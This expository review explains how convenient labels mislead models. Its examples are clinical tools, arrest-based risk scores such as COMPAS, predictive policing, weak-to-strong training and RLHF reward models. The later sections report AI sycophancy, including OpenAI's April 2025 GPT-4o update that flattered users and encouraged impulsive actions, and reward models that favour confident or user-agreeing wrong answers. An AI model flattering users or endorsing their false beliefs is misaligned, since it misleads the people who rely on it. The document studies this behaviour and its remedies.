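Hospitals already record spending, doctors' orders and radiologists' grades, so these are easier to use as labels than better measures. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined how often such convenience determines the label and what developers do when they notice the problem. They searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 about developing tools that use the text in patients' records to support clinical decisions, and found ten that met their criteria.

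For each of the ten papers, the reviewers worked out what the model would have to predict to achieve its stated clinical goal, and compared this with the label the paper used. Three had a clear mismatch. The sample is too small and specialised to estimate how common the problem is in medicine. The reviewers also relied on what each paper disclosed, so they may have missed problems in the other seven.

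One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's official priority rules. Its developers trained it on past decisions that did not always follow those rules, because too few referrals had been sorted correctly and relabelling the rest by hand would have taken too long. A model trained on such decisions can learn the habits that the rules were meant to replace.

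Another tool was supposed to find depression in cancer patients earlier, because doctors often overlook it. The labels came from recorded diagnoses, so patients with undiagnosed depression counted as not depressed. The developers tried several other proxies but found none good enough. If doctors tend to miss depression in patients who say little about their feelings, the model would learn to give low scores to the patients it was meant to help.

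The third tool was meant to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. Its label was the treatment each patient had been referred to, and the data did not include whether the patient got better. Even a model that predicted every referral correctly could not show which treatment worked best.

The developers of all three tools discussed these limitations in their papers. According to Kernahan and colleagues, the developers continued because the available data could still serve other goals. Two teams could save clinicians time by automating an existing process, even if they could not improve its decisions. The back pain team could test whether adding text from patients' records made predictions more accurate, which required only that every model use the same label.

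These are legitimate research goals, but the papers' summaries made the tools sound closer to the original aim than they were. The back pain paper's abstract referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". The depression paper's summary described a model that identifies patients at risk of depression, without mentioning that it had learned only from diagnosed cases. A hospital that relied on this summary could buy the tool to find overlooked patients, when it finds patients like those its doctors already diagnose.

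Kernahan and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what they need to predict before they choose a dataset, and that funders and institutions invest in collecting suitable labels. For the back pain tool, this would mean following patients after treatment. For depression, it could mean screening a sample of cancer patients, whether or not their doctors suspect it. Even a modest sample would let the developers estimate how many cases the recorded diagnoses miss and check whether the model misses the same ones.

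## Arrests as labels for crime

Courts can't screen a sample of people to estimate how many crimes arrest records miss, as a hospital can for illnesses missing from its records, because offenders hide what they do and no examination reveals it. Surveys of victims and offenders give partial estimates, with errors of their own.

Many courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use them. Before a trial, the tools estimate the probability of a new arrest or a missed court date, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019). Other tools predict a new conviction or a return to prison. Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness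 in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a return to prison does not always mean a new crime. For example, a person may go back for breaking a condition of release.

Courts directly observe who misses a hearing, so that label is close to its construct. A new arrest is a much weaker proxy for a new offence.

### From offence to arrest

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps between an offence and an arrest. Police learn of an offence if somebody reports it or if officers discover it, as often happens with drug possession and drink-driving. Officers then decide whether to record it. If they identify a suspect, they may make an arrest, issue a fine or give a warning. A conviction also requires a charge and a guilty verdict, so using convictions as labels excludes some wrongful arrests but misses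 even more offences.

Most offences never lead to an arrest. US victims reported about 61% of aggravated assaults to the police in 2018, but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. If a quarter of those reported rapes and sexual assaults led to an arrest, only about six in 100 of all such offences would. Police can also favour some victims over others when they record complaints. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones.

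If every reoffender had the same chance of arrest, scores trained on arrests would be too low but would still rank people correctly, as in the first hiring example. In practice the chance depends on the offence, the place, the person and how often they offend. If each offence carries a 10% risk of arrest, a person who commits ten has a 65% chance of at least one arrest.

### The dispute over COMPAS

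*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use. It used the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new charge within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Critics replied that COMPAS was *calibrated*, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of re-arrest. Researchers later proved that when re-arrest rates differ between groups, a calibrated score generally can't also give each group the same rate of high-risk ratings among people who aren't re-arrested.

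Both sides measured error against recorded crime. ProPublica took its two-year benchmark from the tool's makers. It wrote that one 18-year-old "did not reoffend", and based this on the fact that nobody had charged her with a new crime.

Many later studies share this weakness. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that researchers commonly test fairness methods on the COMPAS data without accounting for its measurement errors. Neil and Zanger-Tishler found in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) that most tests for racial bias in risk assessment tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

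### How much hidden offending would overturn a finding

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many defendants would need to have committed a new crime without being arrested to change the conclusions about COMPAS. They assumed that everyone with a new arrest had reoffended and, for simplicity, that all of these hidden reoffenders were white. Their figures can also be read as the extra share of hidden reoffenders among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

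Undetected reoffending can make the measured false positive rate too high or too low, depending on how the undetected reoffenders were rated. Suppose police re-arrest 40 of 100 white defendants, and 14 of the other 60 have high-risk ratings. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, then appears to be 23%, as it was for white defendants in Broward County. Now suppose 12 of those 60 reoffended without being re-arrested, which would raise the white reoffending rate to about the Black re-arrest rate. If six of the 12 had high-risk ratings, the true false positive rate is 8 out of 48, or 17%. If none did, it is 14 out of 48, or 29%.

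About half of the white defendants with a new arrest had high-risk ratings. If hidden reoffenders resemble them, the first case is closer to the truth, and the gap between Black and white defendants is wider than ProPublica reported. Fogliato and colleagues found larger disparities for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders. This is evidence against the argument that the gap in error rates only reflects how often each group reoffends.

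The defence based on calibration is also fragile. COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at about 7% it could fail whatever the hidden reoffenders' scores. In a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all scored 8 out of 10, and only 30 were needed when the researchers limited how concentrated they could be. In each case, white defendants would reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score.

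Offending that doesn't lead to arrest can also undermine a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending if 1,001 white reoffenders, 6.9% of the total, had escaped arrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match their arrests would have introduced a bias.

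These calculations show what could be true, including unlikely extremes, but do not estimate how many offences police miss. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the bounds with a more general method and cautioned that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading. Whether the COMPAS findings are wrong depends on how arrest rates actually differ between groups.

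### Arrest rates for violent offences

Researchers often regard arrests for violent crimes as the least biased label, partly because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this view using FBI data on about 3.5 million incidents that police recorded in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both listed as Black or white. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

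| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders. For murder and rape, the differences within states were small. Much of the gap for assaults came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points.

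Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't separate these explanations. They also can't isolate the effect of an offender's race, because the estimate changed in size and even direction depending on the sample of crimes. Lantz and Wenger, whom Fogliato and colleagues cite, made a closer comparison by studying crimes that Black and white people had committed together. Police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

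The FBI data also miss unreported crimes, which in 2019 included about three in five violent victimisations. When police make no arrest, the offender's description depends on victims or witnesses, who may be mistaken. The records count most Hispanic people as white and do not identify wrongful arrests. Some agencies may leave out incidents that led to no arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

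Despite these limits, the differences between cities are large enough to matter for a risk score. A model trained on arrests across Tennessee would probably underestimate violent reoffending among people like Memphis's offenders, most of whom are Black. Critics of COMPAS usually fear the opposite error. The model would also tend to underestimate the risk of rape relative to assault, because reported rapes lead to an arrest less often.

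*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that arrests exaggerate Black people's share of violent crime as well as drug crime. It cites high arrest rates for violence that lead to proportionately fewer convictions. That pattern could reflect wrongful or poorly supported arrests, which the FBI data would not reveal. But a high arrest rate per resident does not show a high arrest rate per offence, and Fogliato and colleagues found no general excess of arrests among Black offenders in reported violent crimes.

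### Drug offences and long arrest records

The case is stronger for drug offences, which police mostly discover through their own efforts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. That is nearly three times as many arrests per Black user as per other user. Differences in how much people use, or whether they sell, could explain some of the gap, but Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use drugs and to sell them.

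Zilka and colleagues estimated how such differences affect four risk tools already in use. They simulated the offences missing from the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, by dividing the number of arrests in each group by the group's estimated arrest rate. For example, ten arrests at a rate of 5% imply 200 offences. The rates came from a national survey in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving, and from a survey of crime victims.

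Among people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, Black people's scores were 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people's on a 100-point scale. Among people with similar simulated offending, the gap was 4.5 to about 11 points. Black people tended to have longer arrest records than white people for the same amount of offending, which raised their scores.

These tools use past arrests as cues and future arrests as the label. Both can contain the same enforcement bias, so checking scores against re-arrest may make a biased cue look accurate. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one county and had to assume how unrecorded offences were spread among individuals. The gap between Black and white people's scores persisted when they varied these assumptions.

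### Unequal reporting and police patrols

Other models predict where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Vendors including PredPol have responded to concerns about biased arrests by saying they rely on victims' reports instead. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tests whether this solves the problem.

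The researchers used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these rates and fitted a model similar to PredPol's, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. Each day, the model selected the 50 squares with the highest predicted risk on a one-kilometre grid.

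When trained on all crimes, the model chose about the right number of squares in each district. When trained on only reported crimes, it chose 20% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A larger share of residents were victims in Usaquén (18%) than in Kennedy (13%), but only 13% of victims in Usaquén reported the crime, compared with 28% in Kennedy. That gives about 2.3 reports per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Kennedy appears to have the higher crime rate in the reported data.

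Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate made the number of selected squares roughly correct in many districts, but the selected squares were often the wrong ones. If few victims report crimes, chance strongly affects which squares have reports, and the division magnifies these random differences. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square.

The simulation generated crimes from the same kind of process that the model assumes, so real-world predictions could be worse. It does not show that poor districts are generally disadvantaged, since Usaquén is among Bogotá's wealthiest. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses crime records to find areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas. Determining why they differ still requires victim surveys or other independent data.

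### How deployment changes later labels

When police act on a model's predictions, the model can influence its own future training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses a simple case in which one officer chooses which of two areas to patrol according to past crime counts. If both areas have equal crime but the first accounts for 60% of recorded crimes, the officer spends 60% of days there and finds about 60% of new crimes there, so the initial imbalance persists in the records. If the first area has 10% more crime than the second, its share of newly discovered crimes rises to 62%, and the officer then patrols it more often.

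This loop is most likely for crimes that officers discover themselves. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises a study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that a model trained on drug arrests in Oakland would concentrate patrols in minority neighbourhoods. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, argues that reports of serious crimes with victims depend less on police presence.

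Patrols can also deter crime. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime in Pittsburgh fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. A model retrained on the lower figures might send officers elsewhere because the patrols had worked. It is still difficult to simulate these effects together. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and ignores deterrence.

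Court scores can affect their labels in similar ways. Developers can observe new offences in the community only among people judges release. If high scores lead to closer supervision, officers may detect more offences, which would make the scores look accurate. But supervision may also prevent offences, which would make the scores look too high. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating how a tool changes decisions and outcomes, as well as how accurately it predicts.

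### Whether re-arrest is what a court should predict

One defence of these labels is that a court has a limited task. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) says that bail judges have a narrow, measurable legal objective, which is to release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial. If a new arrest counts as the relevant misconduct and a model predicts it accurately, no better label is needed. This defence works well when the outcome is a missed hearing, or when a jail needs to forecast how many people it will hold.

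Re-arrest is an imperfect label for risk to public safety. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), describes the usual target of risk assessment as future crime. A crime harms its victim whether or not police arrest anyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that bail and parole decisions are supposed to concern violent crime, while COMPAS's definition of reoffending includes any new misdemeanour. ProPublica's count of reoffences included driving with an expired licence. Researchers still use re-arrest because they lack a better label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses it in a test on COMPAS data, calling it an acceptable proxy but a debatable choice.

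Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that making COMPAS fairer need not reduce its accuracy about violent crime. They may be right, because a model that is less accurate on a biased label can be more accurate on the construct. But they have no independent measure of violent offending to show that this happens, and the differences in arrest rates between cities suggest that an adjustment suited to drug arrests could worsen predictions of violence.

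Even a perfect forecast of re-arrest could mislead a judge. Suppose a defendant in Nashville and another in Memphis each have a 20% chance of committing one simple assault that the victim reports. At the two cities' arrest rates, the Nashville defendant has about an 11% chance of being arrested for such an assault, and the Memphis defendant about 5%. The forecast would rate the Nashville defendant as about twice as risky, although both are equally likely to assault someone.

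## Language models trained on weaker models' labels and on human preferences

We can't measure how much of the label error a crime model has learned, because nobody knows exactly which offences are missing from arrest records. Researchers can measure this if they create the faulty labels themselves and keep the correct ones for testing. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this with language models at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

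The researchers first trained the small, weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

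If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, a score of 0.6. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would score 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and judging sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size, but they recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. In preference modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, students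 usually recovered only about 10%.

In preference modelling, the labels treated as correct were people's choices. A student that closed the whole gap would match the ceiling model at predicting those choices, including any bias in them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recovering the truth in tasks such as chess, where some moves are objectively better than others.

The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, because they had already read large amounts of human text about similar questions. Burns and colleagues found a comparable effect in image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures and so lacked this advantage. A supervisor with 56.6% accuracy produced a student with 64.2% accuracy, which recovered 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling of 74.9%.

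### How much the students copied

A weak model's labels depend only on the text it receives, so all its errors are systematic. Burns and colleagues therefore expected recovery to fall to zero with unlimited data. But their student models outperformed the weak supervisors after brief training on limited data.

The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must be repeating the supervisor's errors in at least 15% of cases. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

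Students copied their supervisors more as training continued. In preference modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point required the correct labels.

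They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method helped little, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size. It relies on the student already being more capable at the task than its supervisor.

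### Why a student can be better than its labels

One explanation is that the student can represent the truth more easily than it can represent its supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features by squared loss. With enough data, the student's error is the error it would make even with correct labels, plus only the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent.

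Suppose the student's features can represent the truth exactly. Supervisor A has a mean squared error of 5, of which the student's features can represent 1. Supervisor B has an error of 3, and the features can represent all of it. The student ends up with an error of 1 if trained on A's labels and 3 if trained on B's, so the less accurate supervisor produces the more accurate student.

A developer generally can't tell which supervisor is the better teacher by comparing the supervisors' predictions. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ in the correct labels but not in the two supervisors' predictions. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without correct labels, no method can reliably do better than a coin toss at distinguishing the two situations. As in Im and Grigas's analysis of noisy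 labels, the remedy is to obtain some correct labels. A small number can be enough in Li and Cai's setting, because the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and not on the student's complexity.

Another explanation is that a supervisor can teach cues it cannot use itself. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified image task with easy and hard cues. For example, a dog's face might be easy to recognise and its tail hard. The weak model recognises only faces, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. When a picture shows both, it labels the picture correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from that picture what tails look like. The student can then classify pictures that show only a tail. With plenty of data, this happens early in training, while the student still disagrees with some of the weak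 labels. When the researchers continued training until the student matched all the weak labels, its test error rose nearly to the supervisor's level.

Early stopping is thus one way to keep the teacher's errors out of the student. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in a simple type of network, with the right stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth then cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

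*Regularisation*, which restricts how closely a model can fit its labels, can have a similar effect if it is stronger for the student than for the supervisor. But Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can improve on its supervisor without early stopping, regularisation or greater capacity. In their linear model, the student learns too little if it has too few weak labels and reproduces the supervisor's noise if it has too many. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and others, which found that language models also stopped benefiting from additional weak labels once they had enough. In a second model, the student has a limited number of features, which filters out the supervisor's errors, so additional labels help.

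These theories mostly cover simple models, but they agree that a student is most likely to inherit its supervisor's errors when its features can represent them and it trains long enough, on enough labels, to fit them. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) imply that the weak supervisor should be accurate and that its confidence should match how often it is right. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines supervisors that have learned a misleading cue, such as a background that usually appears with an object. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about.

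### Filtering the weak labels

If a developer can tell which weak labels are probably wrong, they can leave them out of the student's training data. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of a weak model's answers was correct, using the weak model's internal activations. They then trained larger models on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct.

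In one experiment on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor was right 52.6% of the time. The student reached 86.0% accuracy after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, 87.1% with filtered labels and 87.0% with correct labels. On competition mathematics, a supervisor that solved about 4% of the test problems helped a student improve from 10.9% to 22.0%, close to the 22.9% it reached with correct answers.

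The first student had most of its ability before it was trained on the weak labels. It already answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, so Burns and colleagues' formula would show 78% of the gap recovered before this training began. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery from the student's score before training on the weak labels. This baseline serves the same purpose as Dawes's random weights did for linear models that beat their judges.

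Their filter also depends on correct labels, although these can come from a different dataset. The filter worked on new questions in the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, choose labels partly by whether several automatic graders agree. They use the chosen labels to train a model that checks the steps of biological reasoning, for which expert labels are expensive. Mistakes that all the graders share will still pass this filter.

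### How reward models learn from choices

The same difficulty arises with human labels. Developers can't directly measure how good a chatbot's reply is, so they show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores each reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

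Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which *r* is a reply's score:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that the person chose A is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on score differences between replies to the same message.

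With many comparisons, the difference between two replies' scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one endorses the user's mistaken belief, and 60% of people prefer the one that does. The model learns to score that reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons won't remove this difference, just as more ratings wouldn't remove the managers' bias.

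Training the chatbot can then turn a mild preference into a frequent behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step, using *sycophancy* to mean affirming what a user believes even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is larger when training pushes harder for high scores.

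Suppose a chatbot initially endorses a certain false belief in 30% of its replies, and those replies score 0.41 higher than the others. After training, it will endorse the belief in 39% of its replies with β at 1 and in 76% with β at 5, even though people preferred agreement by only 60 to 40.

Real replies differ in many other ways, so the effect depends on which replies score highest. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Training changes little if the chatbot almost never endorsed a claim beforehand. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this predicted whether a model became more sycophantic.

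### Cues that predict approval

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which let them change a reply's style without changing whether it was correct. They tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. An older model did no better than chance at choosing between correct and incorrect solutions of ordinary length, about 170 to 180 words. It chose the correct solution much more often when the researchers padded that solution to about 480 words. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

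Confidence also raised scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt, although the hedged version would be more useful to the reader.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to each question, and the models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, because the test used only questions on which a model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

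These tests show what reward models have learned, but not how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines people's choices directly, using a language model to grade how far replies in three public datasets endorsed the user's claims. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often people preferred the more or the less agreeable reply, and the difference between these shares for two kinds of claim.

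| Dataset | More agreeable reply preferred | Less agreeable reply preferred | Difference, valid factual claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

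In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. When one reply was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Part of this preference is reasonable, because a good reply to a valid claim should agree with it. The clearest sign of a harmful preference is in Chatbot Arena, where people favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that did not endorse such claims, so the preference depends on who judges and what the developer asks them to do.

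A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from reasonable human choices. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, agreement will predict approval, and the model may then favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the data with enough cases in which a good reply corrects the user.

Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Meta team wrote some grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and others that played them down. A small model trained with the instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The team had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

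Some inappropriate agreement also arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by 7 points. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore does not directly measure how much bias it learned from its labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

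Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response.

The trial with users measured whether people liked the answers, which was close to what the new signal had rewarded. A more flattering model could therefore do well in the trial without giving better advice. The testers' doubts were better evidence because they came from a different kind of judgment.

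The episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to adjust its training methods and the model's standing instructions. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over such behaviour even if users liked the model.

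### Removing a learned cue

Some cues, such as length, are fairly easy to remove from a reward model. Fein and colleagues compared a model's internal activations for long and short correct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and subtracted it. In the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

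The same method failed for agreement with the user. When it made a model less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions, it also made the model less likely to accept correct ones, or did other damage. Agreement is partly a valid cue because users are often right, but a reward model can use it well only if it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

Other remedies change the training data or the model's design. If two answers differ in length but are equally good, a developer can label them as a tie. The loss is then smallest when both receive the same score, which teaches the model to ignore length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that should most reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores hardly change with the length of mathematical answers,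 whereas the comparison models gave longer answers lower scores. Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training.

Penalising one cue can increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. When it was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. A confident tone also earns a higher reward, so sounding more confident could make up for some of the reward the chatbot lost by giving shorter answers.

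A developer can miss this by checking the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, such a check can't distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another bias, because a chatbot trained on the corrected rewards writes different answers. They recommend testing those new answers for several biases at once. They reviewed 30 published remedies, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

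### Scattered mistakes and shared preferences

A weak model's mistakes may be hard for a student to learn because they follow no simple rule. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving students labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. When they reversed labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another test, they reversed the labels of the longest examples, and the student learned these errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's mistakes.

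The preferences that people share are more like the errors tied to length. A model can easily detect whether a reply is long, sounds confident or agrees with the user, and these features predict many people's choices, as word count predicts essay grades. Fein and colleagues removed most of one model's preference for length by subtracting a single direction, which suggests that a reward model can represent such a cue very simply.

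This comparison is indirect because Burns and colleagues' patterns of error were artificial and the preference datasets don't record which answers people should have chosen. In another experiment, which comes close to sycophancy, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question, giving the weak model's answer as the speaker's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels by agreeing with the speaker. Its average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The extra reward for confidence had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.05 on these modified questions.

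Burns and colleagues expect future models to imitate people very well, because models learn so much about human behaviour from text. If so, a capable student may copy people's errors more easily than the students in these experiments copied a small model's errors.

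## Tests that show what a model has learned

The OpenAI researchers had kept the correct labels, so they could count the errors that their student models copied. Most developers don't have correct labels for every case, but they may have a reference measure for some people, or several labels with different faults, either of which allows other tests.

### Comparing the model with a reference measure

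Researchers who try to detect mental illness from social media seldom have access to patients' diagnoses, so they often use online behaviour as the label. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three such labels for schizophrenia. The first treated everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation on Twitter as having the illness. The second used people who tweeted that they had been diagnosed. For the third, two psychiatrists read these tweets along with neighbouring ones and kept only the people whose statements seemed genuine. For each label, the team trained a model to distinguish the labelled people from similar Twitter users by the words they used.

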